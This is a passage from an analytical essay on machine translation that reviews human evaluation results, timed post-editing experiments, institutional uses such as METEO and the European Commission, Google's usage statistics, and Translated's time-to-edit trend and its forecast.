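The objection about raters may still apply. According to Kocmi and colleagues, professional translators or similarly experienced linguists assessed six of the language pairs with a human reference, and the reference was in the leading group for five of them. A paid crowd of bilingual speakers, or a university's mix of linguists, researchers and students, assessed the other nine, and the reference was in the leading group for only one, Egyptian Arabic. If the type of rater made no difference, the professionals' pairs would favour the human references at least this strongly about once in 90 times. The languages and the quality of the references also varied, so the difference can't be attributed to the raters alone. But Toral's group found the same pattern in 2018.

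There are other reasons to treat the ratings with caution. A single annotator rated all of the Czech-to-German translations. For English to Chinese, annotators who marked the same texts agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. In the Serbian ratings, a researcher with translation experience found non-existent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. After reassessing 40 documents, the researcher concluded that the official scores might be too low for the human translation, but that Gemini was still clearly better. The organisers add that their reference translations don't get the extra checking that a sworn or published translation would.

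Human raters overturned the automatic ranking. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT had the highest automatic scores in all but one language pair. Its training had rewarded high scores on similar metrics. People rated it well below Gemini in several languages, including Icelandic, where it scored 63.2 and Gemini scored 77.6.

For 2026, WMT released a much larger set of ratings, covering 48 systems and about 561,000 marked errors. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated the results for the 16 language pairs in which their own system took part. Human translation from scratch came first overall. Machine translation corrected by a person came eighth when they averaged over segments and second when they averaged over documents. The two rankings differ because a spoken document is one segment, while a software document can have dozens.

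This doesn't mean that humans regained the lead, because human translations appeared in only six of the 16 pairs, and those six included Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where humans had already been ahead in 2025. The texts were also harder for machines. Many were taken from videos or came with screenshots, and raters judged the translations against the video or image. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on such documents and 88.6 on plain text. A translator who can watch the video has an advantage over a system that gets an imperfect transcript.

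The 2026 human ratings are another reason to distrust small differences in automatic scores. Of the seven model families that Kanojia and colleagues used, Google's TranslateGemma scored best on the learned metric MetricX. Among the translations that the team selected, largely by MetricX, human raters gave TranslateGemma's an average of 54.1 and Gemini's an average of 80.9.

### Large and small languages

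Raw scores don't compare well across languages, because each language has its own annotators and set of systems. The drop from the best system to the tenth-best is easier to interpret. It is five points for English to Chinese and about nine for Czech to German, but 27 for Estonian and 38 for Icelandic. Any serious system comes close to the best available in a large language, but in a small one the choice of system can determine whether the result is usable. In Icelandic, one popular online service, which WMT lists anonymously, scored 51.8, while Gemini scored 77.6.

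The number of speakers alone doesn't explain this. Bhojpuri, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers and relatively little text online, had one of the highest scores in the competition. Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, had by far the lowest. Kocmi and colleagues called the Maasai machine translations largely unusable. But the human translation also scored under ten, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another, so it is unclear how much of the low score was due to poor machine translation.

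A recurring failure in languages with little training text is that the system writes in a better-supported neighbouring language. Several systems wrote Swahili instead of Maasai, and some wrote Hindi instead of Marathi. Automatic metrics can make this worse. When Kanojia and colleagues first let metrics choose the best of many candidate translations, 54 of the 198 texts chosen for Kazakh were in the wrong language, nearly all in Russian, and 63 of the 198 for Belarusian were in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian.

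In 2016, Google's neural system for English to Chinese scored lower than its old system for English to Spanish, even though the switch to neural translation had raised scores more for Chinese than for Spanish.

### Ratings and usefulness

On Google's scale, a 4 meant that the translation kept most of the sentence's meaning, which is roughly what a reader needs to get the gist. The old phrase-based system already averaged more than 4 in five of the six directions, and close to 5 or above in the four involving Spanish or French. Only Chinese to English rose above 4 with the switch to neural translation, from 3.7 to 4.3. Some sentences were worse than the average, so some readers of Spanish and French pages surely gained as well. But by these ratings, most people who wanted the gist of a Spanish web page could get it before neural translation, while readers of Chinese pages had more reason to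 notice the change.

A translation can get a low rating and still be useful. In the Egyptian Arabic test, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers and schools across the Arab world, which is probably why many of them scored under five. The raters were right to mark them down because the task was to write Egyptian, but many Egyptians could have read the text without trouble.

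A high average score also doesn't make raw output safe to publish. For most segments in 2025, at least one system produced a near-perfect translation, but even the best single system often scored below 90. By that standard, some human work is unsafe too, since 10.8 percent of the human-corrected segments that Kanojia and colleagues compared with their own in 2026 scored below 50.

Error counts seem more promising than marks for a post-editor, who has to fix the errors, but MQM weights each error by the harm it does to a reader. That harm can differ widely from the time needed to fix the error. Restoring a missing "no" removes a five-point error in a second or two, while reworking a paragraph of small awkward phrases may take several minutes and remove no more points.

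## Controlled experiments on correcting machine output

Researchers have to time translators to find out whether correcting a machine translation is faster than starting from scratch. A translator can't do both for the same sentence, because the first attempt would help with the second. Researchers therefore usually have each person translate some sentences and correct the others, then swap the two sets for the next person. ALPAC didn't swap the sets in its 1966 trial, in which 23 people averaged the same speed at both tasks.

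Published results report either the increase in a translator's speed or the reduction in time per word, and the two are easy to confuse. If speed rises by a fraction *g*, the time per word falls by 1 − 1/(1 + *g*), so working 100 percent faster saves 50 percent of the time.

### Statistical output already saved time

*A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010) describes a test at the software company Autodesk, which wanted to know how much money machine translation would save. The researchers trained a phrase-based statistical system on the company's translations up to the end of 2008 and tested it on a random sample of the new text from 2009. Twelve translators from three agencies worked for two days from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish, while a program timed every sentence. The researchers discarded the work of one translator,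 who had left misplaced formatting tags uncorrected. The other 11 all worked faster when correcting machine output than when translating from scratch, by between 20 and 131 percent. On average they were 74 percent faster, which saved 43 percent of the time.

About two-thirds of the time saved came from shorter pauses, and the rest came from less typing. People translating from scratch spent 19 percent of their time typing and the rest pausing to read, think or look things up. Machine output cut typing time by 70 percent and pauses by 31 percent. Autodesk's reviewers, who didn't know which samples were post-edited, judged all the samples fit to publish and found mistakes in fewer of the post-edited sentences than of those translated from scratch.

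The test favoured post-editing. The system had learned from the same company's earlier texts, and everyone translated from scratch first, so they had more practice with the software when they post-edited. Slower translators seemed to gain more than fast ones, but the researchers grouped people by the same speeds they used to calculate the gains. ALPAC's test has the same weakness.

In 2013 Green, Heer and Manning, in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, tested the free Google Translate of March 2012, which had not been adapted to the texts. They hired 48 freelance translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, to work on 27 sentences from English Wikipedia, and randomly assigned the sentences to unaided translation or post-editing. Post-editing was significantly faster in all three languages, although the paper gives no percentage. Crowd workers who compared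 the translations in pairs also ranked the post-edited ones higher in every language. The paper reports that six of the 16 translators into German were faster without help, but the chart it cites for this plots quality instead of time.

The suggestions came from Google, but one participant wrote that they were far better than Google's, and that with Google's output it was easier and quicker to start from scratch. This translator's opinion of the service was evidently out of date.

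Earlier results had been mixed. In experiments from 1989-90, which Green and colleagues review, Hans Krings found that on paper, correcting rule-based output took 7 percent less time than translating, but on a computer it took 20 percent more. His participants had to speak their thoughts aloud, which slowed them by nearly a third. In a trial at the company Tilde, correcting machine output saved time but left more errors in the text. Ignacio Garcia found clear gains from Chinese into English but none in smaller tests from English into Chinese. At the Spanish company whose translators corrected rule-based output in 2015, the saving was about 17 percent.

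Post-editing was therefore already worthwhile before 2016 for most of the professionals tested, at least with technical texts or widely used languages. Autodesk put its system into production after the test.

### What a better system was worth

In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (2016), Sanchez-Torron and Koehn measured how much faster people work when the machine output improves. They trained nine statistical systems for English to Spanish, halving the training data each time, from 14.7 million sentences to 57,000. BLEU fell from 30.4 to 24.9. Nine professional translators then corrected the same four news articles. Each translator received a similar amount of text from every system, so no system benefited from having the fastest translators.

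With the best system, the translators needed 4.06 seconds per source word, and with the worst 5.03. The line that best fits the nine averages is

seconds per word = 8.88 − 0.16 × BLEU.

Each additional BLEU point saved about 0.16 seconds a word, or 3 to 4 percent of the time, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.21 seconds. Differences between translators were much larger, with the fastest averaging 2.86 seconds a word and the slowest 6.36.

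Bad machine output also affected the quality of the corrected text. After correction, 24 percent of the sentences from the worst system still fell below a common industry standard, compared with 11 percent from the best. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on time, because the only statistically clear difference was between the worst system and the sixth-best. The study did not include translation from scratch, so it can't show how much time any of the nine systems saved overall.

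Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's result allows a rough estimate of how much editing time neural systems should have saved. The University of Edinburgh's first winning neural system scored 2.7 to 3.9 BLEU points above its statistical systems of the year before. At 0.16 seconds a word for each point, that would save 0.4 to 0.6 seconds a word, or 11 to 15 percent of the time that Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's translators needed with their best system. The estimate applies a Spanish result to German and assumes that neural errors are as quick to fix as statistical ones.

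*Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2019) reviews two experiments that compared statistical and neural systems directly, with different results. For a chapter of a novel, translators worked 18 percent faster with statistical output than from scratch, and 36 percent faster with neural output. Switching from statistical to neural output therefore cut translation time by 13 percent, in line with the estimate. For educational texts, neural output was more fluent but saved no time over statistical output, because it contained more omissions, additions and mistranslations, which can take a lot of reading to find even when they need little typing to fix.

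### Neural output at a bank and in Hindi

Läubli and colleagues tested a neural system with four in-house translators at Migros Bank in Zurich, two working from German into French and two into Italian. The translators used their normal software, which included a translation memory, a store of approved earlier translations that the program offers when a similar sentence comes up. They worked with this software alone in one condition, while in the other it also filled in machine translations for sentences without a close match in the memory. Each translator spent an hour on each of four texts.

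With machine output, the French translators' speed rose from 585 to 934 words an hour, a 60 percent increase that cut their working time by 37 percent. The Italian translators' speed rose 9 percent, which could have been due to chance, and one of them was 8 percent slower. The Italian system had been trained on about half as much banking text as the French one. Two translation lecturers rated every finished text without knowing how it had been produced. They gave the French texts the same average score with and without machine output, and the Italian texts a slightly higher score with it.

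Four translators are too few to distinguish differences between languages from differences between individuals. One French translator produced 1,237 words in one hour with machine output, and that hour accounts for much of the French gain. But the translators already had a translation memory, so machine output had less to add than if they had been translating from scratch.

Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021) report the largest time saving, in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*. Ten professionals worked on 200 sentences of English news, translating half from scratch and correcting machine translations of the other half. The researchers excluded one who had accepted 68 percent of the machine translations unchanged. The other nine translated 359 words an hour from scratch and 979 when correcting, which saved 63 percent of the time.

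Individual changes in speed ranged from a loss of 7 percent to a gain of about 410 percent, and translators who left more sentences unchanged tended to gain more. The translator who got slower had changed every sentence. The three others who accepted no more than 3 percent of sentences unchanged gained between 73 and 105 percent, and the five who accepted at least 16 percent gained between 169 and 411 percent. These five may have recognised good output or checked it less carefully. A small blind comparison found no loss of quality, as five raters preferred the post-edited version 79 times and the other version 58 times, with 98 ties. But it covered only 47 pairs of sentences, too few to show whether the people with the largest gains had missed more errors.

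The percentage saved also looks large because these translators started slowly. From scratch, they translated 359 words an hour, or ten seconds a word, which is much slower than in most of the other experiments. When correcting, they took 3.7 seconds a word, which is quite ordinary.

### Six languages with the same texts

*DivEMT* (2022) describes an experiment in which eighteen professional translators, three for each language, worked on the same short English passages. In every language, one translator did a given passage from scratch, another corrected Google Translate's version, and a third corrected the output of mBART-50, a free multilingual system. The table gives average seconds per English word, the BLEU gap between the two systems, and the seconds saved per point of that gap.

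| Into | From scratch | Correcting Google | Correcting mBART-50 | BLEU gap | Saved per BLEU point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 17.1 | 0.05 |
| Dutch | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 0.10 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 16.2 | 0.03 |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 0.14 |
| Vietnamese | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 0.08 |

Correcting was faster than translating in every language with both systems, and Google Translate's output was always faster to correct than mBART-50's. The published gains in speed, which don't quite match these averages, range from 32 percent for Vietnamese to 119 percent for Dutch with Google Translate, and from 10 percent for Arabic to 95 percent for Italian with mBART-50. Translators into Arabic, Turkish and Ukrainian gained a lot of speed with Google Translate but only a little with mBART-50.

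BLEU was a poor predictor of which languages would gain most. Google's system scored highest on Vietnamese, where it helped least, and lowest on Dutch, where it helped most. Within each language, though, the better-scoring system saved time.

Every translator worked faster with machine output, yet four of the 18 believed that it had slowed them down. The researchers suspect that people remember the worst suggestions more than the average ones. They did not assess the quality of the finished translations, so some of the time saved could have come from less careful checking. They also chose languages for which the systems already scored reasonably well, so the results can't be extended to poorly supported languages.

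### Why BLEU stopped predicting editing time

Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, repeated the 2016 experiment with neural systems and got a very different result. Fifteen professionals corrected English-to-Czech output from 13 systems, working on news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. They also translated some passages from scratch and corrected some human translations without knowing that a person had written them. Seventeen other professionals then revised their work.

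Across all 13 systems, each additional BLEU point was associated with 0.044 seconds more editing per word. Among the eight best systems, each point was associated with 0.514 seconds less per word, three times the saving found in 2016. Zouhar and colleagues warn against taking either figure at face value. They conclude that the link between BLEU and editing time is weak for neural systems, and that companies shouldn't expect small improvements in automatic scores to save much time.

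Much of the conflict with the 2016 result disappears because the differences in BLEU were so small. The eight best Czech systems all scored between 35.2 and 37.6. On the 2016 line, that gap of 2.4 points corresponds to about 0.4 seconds a word, but average times for these systems ranged from 4.1 to 8.3 seconds a word. Something other than BLEU was therefore causing differences about ten times as large as the one the researchers were looking for.

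Differences between translators are the most likely cause. The 15 versions of each of the eight documents were divided among 15 people, and no one saw the same system twice, so only eight people edited each system's output, with one document each. A slow translator given a long document could make a good system look bad. In 2016, every translator had edited a similar amount of each system's output, so most of these differences cancelled out. The 2016 systems' scores were also spread evenly over 5.5 BLEU points, which makes a trend much easier to detect than when most systems score close together at the top.

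That can't be the whole explanation, because the Czech systems as a group covered a wider range of BLEU scores than those of 2016. The weakest scored 12 points below Google Translate. By the 2016 line, correcting its output should have taken almost two seconds a word longer, but it took only 0.6 seconds longer. In the six-language experiment, gaps of 6 to 17 points also saved less, between 0.03 and 0.14 seconds a point. Large differences in BLEU still save time with neural systems, but each point seems to save less than it did with statistical ones.

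One reason may be that BLEU tracks the amount of editing more closely than the time it takes. Translators did make fewer changes to the output of better Czech systems. In the Hindi experiment, Ahsan and colleagues compared each machine sentence with the translator's own corrected version. The resulting BLEU score correlated at −0.71 with keystrokes but only −0.56 with time. At Autodesk, the translator who made the most changes was also the fastest. As output improves, translators do less typing relative to reading, and BLEU can't measure how long they take to decide that a sentence is right.

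The Czech experiment is also the main exception to the rule that neural output saves time. Translators needed 6.0 seconds a word to translate from scratch. Correcting machine output took an average of 5.8 seconds a word across the 13 systems, and for six of them it took longer than translating from scratch. But differences between people affect this comparison too, because the from-scratch figure comes from only eight translators. The time measurements were also noisy. The researchers counted at most ten seconds a word of thinking before the first edit, and they report that this choice had a large effect on the results.

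### Language models and better tools

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 300 freelance translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each had access to one of 13 large language models or worked without help. Tasks took an average of 601 seconds without a model and 414 with one, or 31 percent less time. Three professionals graded the results from 1 to 7. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

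The 13 models ranged from small ones to the best of 2024, so Merali could measure the effect of a better model. Each tenfold increase in training computation cut the time by 12.3 percent and raised the grade by 0.25 points. The time saved was 21.1 percent for translators who had been slower than the median on a first task without help, and 4.9 percent for the faster half. This is better evidence than Autodesk's or ALPAC's that slow translators gain more, because it compares people who used different models and measures their gains on different tasks from the one used to sort them by speed.

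It is less informative about the best translators. Participants came from the online marketplaces Freelancer and Fiverr and needed only one year of professional experience. The texts were short, and finishing the first task quickly may indicate haste as well as skill.

Two later experiments tested tools for working with machine output. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professionals corrected a neural system's translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw plain text, while others saw likely errors highlighted, either by a program or based on other professionals' corrections. Good highlights should help a lot if finding errors takes most of the time.

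None of the highlighting methods made people consistently faster, not even the one based on human corrections. Speed depended much more on the individual translator than on the highlighting. But the Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than twice as much text as those who didn't. To test thoroughness, Sarti and colleagues had planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed negations, and translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of them. Several participants said they checked every sentence anyway, because they couldn't rely on the highlights to cover every error. No one in the experiment translated from scratch, so it doesn't show how much time the machine output saved.

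Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different design in *CHORUS*. Thirty licensed English-Chinese translators used both an ordinary chat window with GPT-5.3 and a program in which separate agents suggested changes to accuracy, terminology, style and so on. They finished in 33.8 percent less time with the program, and their translations scored higher on BLEU and COMET. Part of the gain may come from the awkwardness of revising a translation in a chat window, where users have to repeat their instructions. Even so, the way translators receive the output can matter as much as a large improvement in the output. The experiment had no condition without AI, so it doesn't show how much time GPT-5.3 saved over translating unaided.

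Two other recent studies also lack a comparison with translation from scratch. For *APEX-VW* (2026), two linguists corrected English-to-Spanish translations of health texts produced by four providers' systems, including OpenAI's. Each linguist handled different providers, so the effect of the system can't be separated from that of the linguist. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) timed translators and language-technology experts as they corrected three systems' French translations of research abstracts.

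### Whether the saving jumped, and whether it is levelling off

The experiments that do include translation from scratch are easier to compare in seconds per word. The Autodesk figures below are for a typical 20-word sentence, and the bank figures are per word of the translation instead of the source.

| Texts and target language | System | From scratch | Correcting | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
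| Autodesk texts, four languages, 2010 | Statistical | 5.2 | 3.1 | 40% |
| Software manual, Spanish, 2015 | Rule-based | 3.3 | 2.7 | 17% |
| Bank texts, French, 2019 | Neural | 6.2 | 3.9 | 37% |
| Bank texts, Italian, 2019 | Neural | 8.0 | 7.3 | 8% |
| News, Hindi, 2021 | Neural | 10.0 | 3.7 | 63% |
| Mixed texts, Czech, 2021 | Neural, 13 systems | 6.0 | 5.8 | 3% |
| Short general texts, Dutch, 2022 | Neural, Google | 4.4 | 2.1 | 53% |
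| Short general texts, Vietnamese, 2022 | Neural, Google | 5.9 | 4.6 | 22% |

These experiments show no jump from the older systems to the neural ones. Autodesk's statistical system saved more time in 2010 than several neural systems did a decade later. But the studies differ in almost every other way. Autodesk's system covered the company's vocabulary, while the later general-purpose systems had to handle texts on any subject. The bank's translators had a translation memory when they worked without machine translation, while most of the others had no aid. Some participants worked in the software they used every day, and others used a bare research program that showed one sentence at a time.

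A closer comparison is available for German and French. An earlier test of statistical output in a realistic working environment, cited by Ahsan and colleagues, saved an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the time. The bank's neural system saved 37 percent. If the two tests were otherwise alike, neural output would take about a quarter less time to correct than statistical output. The corresponding reduction was 13 percent for the novel and zero for the educational texts. The switch from statistical to neural systems therefore probably helped many post-editors, but by less than the introduction of statistical output had helped at Autodesk. It increased the gains for people who already benefited from post-editing, and it probably made post-editing faster than translating from scratch for some others, especially in languages that statistical systems had handled badly.

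There is some evidence that the saving is levelling off. Czech translators needed 3.2 seconds a word to correct a human translation, a little over half the time they needed to translate from scratch. If perfect machine output took as long to check as a human translation, it would save them about 47 percent of their time. The machine output they corrected fastest already saved 32 percent. The limit is lower for people who translate quickly, which fits the small gains that Merali's faster translators got from better models. For the slower half, the gains were still large in 2024. However, Merali fitted a straight line to the results, which can't show where gains begin to shrink.

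The limit also depends on how thoroughly people check. Experiments lasting a few hours or days test this poorly, because participants know they are being watched and have little time to learn which errors a system tends to make. These experiments also leave out ordinary interruptions. At Autodesk, the researchers removed the 1.6 percent of sentences that had taken more than five minutes, and those sentences accounted for 22 percent of all the time recorded.

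## Use by organisations and the public before and after 2016

Some organisations have used machine translation every working day for decades. The US Air Force kept using it after ALPAC questioned the cost. In 1970 it replaced its Russian-to-English program with Systran, a newer rule-based system by Peter Toma, who had worked on machine translation at Georgetown.

### Weak systems that found a use

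Four of the best-known early users all relied on rule-based systems. The volumes are approximate.

| User and system | In service | Volume | Raw or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, Systran | From 1970 | Tens of thousands of pages a year | Partly corrected |
| European Commission, Systran | 1976 to 2010 | Around 200,000 pages a year by the late 1990s | Corrected by translators, but officials also read it raw |
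| Canadian weather service, METEO | 1977 to 2001 | Nearly 30 million words a year around 1990 | Published with few corrections |
| Pan American Health Organization, SPANAM and ENGSPAN | From 1980 and 1985 | Millions of words in all | Corrected by staff translators |

METEO, which translated weather bulletins from English into French, came closest to publishing raw output. Weather bulletins are about as easy as text can be for a machine, because the sentences are short and hardly use tenses, and the same few hundred words recur every day alongside place names. "Front" and "high" have many meanings in English but only one each in a forecast, so the dictionary didn't need rules to choose between them. The program sent any sentence it couldn't analyse to a human translator. Bar-Hillel had named meteorologists' messages as a possible use for machine translation in 1951.

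The University of Montreal group that built METEO also built Taum-Aviation, which translated aircraft maintenance manuals but cost more than human translation. The group used similar methods for both systems, but maintenance manuals have a far larger vocabulary than weather forecasts, and their sentences are long and complex.

The Air Force had no such control over its texts, which covered most of science and engineering, but its readers' knowledge could make up for flaws in the translation. According to *The precursors and the pioneers*, Richard Richens, who edited a journal of plant-breeding abstracts in the 1940s, had already found that linguists who didn't know the subject translated much worse than scientists who were unsure of the grammar. He and the computer pioneer Andrew Booth devised a method that only looked up the stems and endings of words. From a French sentence about growth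 hormones, it produced "hormone m of growth act m on certain m species m", in which *m* marks a plural.

A plant breeder can work out "growth hormones act on certain species" from that output without knowing any French. The start of the same sentence is harder, because the French says that something is not surprising but the method gave "not is not/step astonish". French uses two words for "not", and the second can also mean "step". A reader who took both as separate negatives would get the opposite meaning. Expert readers could therefore learn a lot from very poor output, as the scientists at Oak Ridge and Euratom did, but their expertise protected them less well against a mistranslated negative.

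The Pan American Health Organization needed finished texts, so its translators corrected all the machine output. It built its own systems, first for Spanish into English and then for English into Spanish. The translators worked closely with the developers, who could add a term to the dictionary when it kept needing correction. The texts covered a wider subject than weather, but they were still one organisation's documents on public health.

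Long service doesn't prove that a system saved money, since the Air Force kept its earlier system running despite ALPAC's cost figures. METEO is better evidence, because a forecast is useless by the next day and translators found the bulletins tedious. All four cases show that organisations found texts or readers that suited weak systems long before good ones existed.

### What Google's figures show

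Systran, the Air Force's supplier, also powered AltaVista's free 1997 service, the first online translation the public used widely. Google followed in 2001 with a system for eight languages. According to Computerwoche's *Google Translate has more than 200 million active users*, Och, who later announced the statistical system that replaced it, admitted that this first system "wasn't very good" and hardly improved for several years.

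Google has published usage figures for its translation service from time to time, usually to mark an anniversary or a new feature.

| Date | Users | Text translated | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Over 200 million a month | About 1 million books a day | 64 |
| January 2015 | Over 500 million a month | Over 1 billion translations a day | |
| Late 2015 | 500 million | Over 100 billion words a day | 90 |
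| April 2016 | Over 500 million | Over 100 billion words a day | |
| 2018 | Over half a billion | Over 143 billion words a day | Over 100 |
| April 2026 | Over 1 billion a month | About 1 trillion words a month | Almost 250 |

The first row comes from a post by Och (Google, 2012), who estimated that Google's system translated in roughly a day what all the world's professional translators produced in a year, and that it therefore did most of the world's translation. At 100,000 words per book, the million books' worth of text it translated each day came to 100 billion words. Producing that much in a year would take 200,000 translators at half a million words each, which is a plausible size for the profession. Even if Och's estimate was ten times too high, Google was translating more than 30 times as many words as professional translators were. Machines had therefore overtaken human translators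 in volume at least four years before Google switched to neural translation.

The table gives no evidence that use accelerated after 2016. The number of users grew 2.5-fold in the 33 months before January 2015, or about 40 percent a year. It then took up to 11 years to double. For text, the clearest comparison is between the minimum of 100 billion words a day that Turovsky, the product lead for Google Translate, gave in late 2015 and the 143 billion in Google's *Twenty years of building for everyone* three years later. If Google counted the same things both times, volume grew by at most about 43 percent over the period that includes the switch, or around 13 percent a year.

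The figures are too crude to rule out a smaller jump. "Over 500 million" could mean 510 million or 800 million, and the published figure probably stayed the same from 2015 to 2018 because Google didn't update it. The 2012 count also covered only the Google Translate website, so some of the growth by 2015 may come from counting people who used the service elsewhere. None of the totals separates languages that switched to neural translation early from those that switched late.

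The latest figure, from *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026), is about a trillion words a month, or 33 billion a day, less than a quarter of the 2018 figure. The drop probably reflects a change in what is counted, since people are unlikely to be translating so much less. Yao's total covers Google Translate, Search and two tools for translating what is on a screen or in front of a camera, but Yao doesn't mention web pages that people translate in their browser. Slator's *Google Translation Machine Translation Volumes Among Topics at Google IO Conference* reports that Google translated 20 billion web pages in April 2021 alone. At that volume, a trillion words would come to only 50 words a page, so the 2026 total almost certainly leaves out most web page translations. It also can't include the translations that people now get from other companies' chatbots.

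### Phones, cameras and languages

Several other changes made machine translation easier to access in the same years. Mobile traffic to Google Translate more than quadrupled in the year to April 2012. In January 2015, Google brought camera translation and a conversation mode to iPhones, and that October it let Android users translate text without leaving the app they were in. The phone app had over 300 million installs by November 2015. According to Google's history of the app, it reached 500 million when the move to neural translation was well under way. It later passed a billion. Much of that growth would probably have happened without neural translation, because more people had smartphones.

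Cameras let people use machine translation in more situations, but added relatively few words to the total. In 2021 Google's camera tool translated a billion words a day, less than one percent of the daily total Google reported in 2018. But travellers could point a camera at a menu whose characters they couldn't type into a text box, which no improvement in translation quality would have let them do.

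The most popular languages have changed little. In April 2016, Google said the most common translations were between English and Spanish, Arabic, Russian, Portuguese and Indonesian. Yao's list for 2026 again starts with English to Spanish and includes Indonesian, Portuguese and Arabic. Turkish, Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam have joined it, which Yao attributes to more people being online. If better output had been the main reason people used the service, Chinese should have risen, since raters saw the largest gains in Chinese in 2016. This is a weak test, though, because Google's websites are mostly blocked in mainland China.

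Many of these users also don't need a good translation. The phrase people most often asked Google to translate in April 2026 was "Thank you", which they could find in any phrase book. About a third of people who use the service on a phone are learning or practising a language.

### The European Commission's own system

The Commission stopped using Systran in 2010 after a legal dispute with the company. It introduced its own statistical system in 2013 and a neural successor, eTranslation, in 2017. The Commission's translators use eTranslation alongside their store of earlier translations, and officials can use it to read documents in languages they don't know. National administrations and small businesses in Europe also have access.

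EU laws are equally binding in all 24 official languages, so a mistranslation can change someone's legal rights. Translators therefore correct machine translation output before publication, and the benefit depends on how fast they can do it. Macken, Prou and Tezcan compared the speeds of 20 European Commission translators in 2020. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) reports that their individual averages ranged from 450 to 720 words an hour without machine translation and from 410 to 910 with it. The top speed rose by about a quarter while the lowest fell slightly, so some translators may have gained nothing, even in an institution with plentiful training data and decades of experience.

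### Time to edit

The longest published record of translators at work comes from Translated, a translation company in Rome. Its freelancers use Matecat, an online program that suggests a machine translation for each sentence and records how long they spend on the sentence. Translated divides that time by the number of words in the source sentence and calls the result "time to edit". A 20-word sentence that takes 50 seconds to check and correct has a time to edit of 2.5 seconds per word.

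The average editing time fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds by January 2023, according to The Next Web (2023). Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, published after a conference talk in 2022, describes the fall as "surprisingly linear". The translators used Google's statistical system in 2015 and 2016, then Google's neural one, and from 2018 increasingly ModernMT, Translated's own neural system, which learns from their corrections. The company had expected a drop each time a new type of system arrived, but didn't see one. The company suggests that the effect was gradual because translators could choose when to upgrade.

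Average editing time fell steadily by about 0.2 seconds a year, which makes a large jump unlikely. A jump equal to ten years of progress would have cut the average by two seconds at once. The controlled experiments suggest a saving of 11 to 15 percent, which would be about half a second, or a little over two years of progress. Gradual upgrades could easily hide a jump of that size. But the data include only a year or two of statistical output, so they can't show whether progress was slower before neural systems. If editing time had been flat until 2015, the gradual arrival of neural translation could explain the whole decline.

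### What the average leaves out

The record covers over two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, far more than any experiment. Translated kept only completed, high-quality jobs into six languages for which machine translation already worked well (English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). It left out sentences that resembled an earlier translation, and jobs for large customers, whose customised systems do much better than average. It also left out sentences that took more than ten seconds a word, because the translator had probably been interrupted or the sentence was unusually hard.

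The most important exclusion from time to edit is sentences that translators left unchanged. Suppose checking a good sentence takes one second a word and correcting a bad one takes three. If the share of good sentences rises from 10 to 40 percent, the time for the whole text falls from 2.8 to 2.2 seconds a word, but time to edit stays at 3 because it covers only the bad ones. The measure can therefore miss one of the main ways machine translation saves work. The ten-second limit may also hide progress, since it would have removed more of the very bad sentences in the early years.

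Other changes could have contributed to the decline, so it may overstate the improvement in machine output. Matecat became easier to use, and translators gained experience with post-editing. Translated considers the effects of changes in the tool and in the quality of the finished work negligible, citing the stable time that people take over perfect translations and a roughly constant number of errors in the delivered texts. This evidence doesn't account for changes in the mix of texts or in the people the company picks for each job.

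### The forecast of one second

The company Translated predicted that time to edit would fall to one second per word within several years. Its best translators need that long to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes, and the company calls the point where machine output matches this "singularity". From two seconds in 2022, a fall of 0.2 seconds a year would bring the time to one second in 2027. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives 2027 or 2028, although it also puts the yearly fall at just over a tenth of a second, which would take until about 2032.

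The forecast compares an average taken only from sentences that someone edited with a one-second-a-word standard for sentences that need no editing. Editing a sentence takes time on top of checking it, so the average should level off well above one second, even if machine output keeps improving. Translators in the Czech experiment needed 3.2 seconds a word even to correct human translations, so one second is a demanding standard for anyone outside Translated's selected group.

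Equal editing time wouldn't mean equal quality either. The translation company Translated reported about 50 errors per thousand words in raw machine output, or about one a sentence. That fell to 10 after a professional corrected the text and to 5 after a second professional did. A translator may fix most of the errors in the raw output in a few seconds, but someone who reads it unedited is left with all of them.

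Translated has a commercial interest in the result because it sells machine translation and human correction together, and a chart that points towards perfect translation is good publicity for both. The underlying records aren't public, so nobody else can test how the exclusions affect the trend.

The latest published figure for time to edit, in OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (March 2026), is still close to two seconds. Had the original trend continued, it would have been about 1.3 seconds by then. The article gives no date for the measurement and most likely repeats the old one. If the figure is current, the decline stopped soon after the forecast.

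### Ninety million words at one agency

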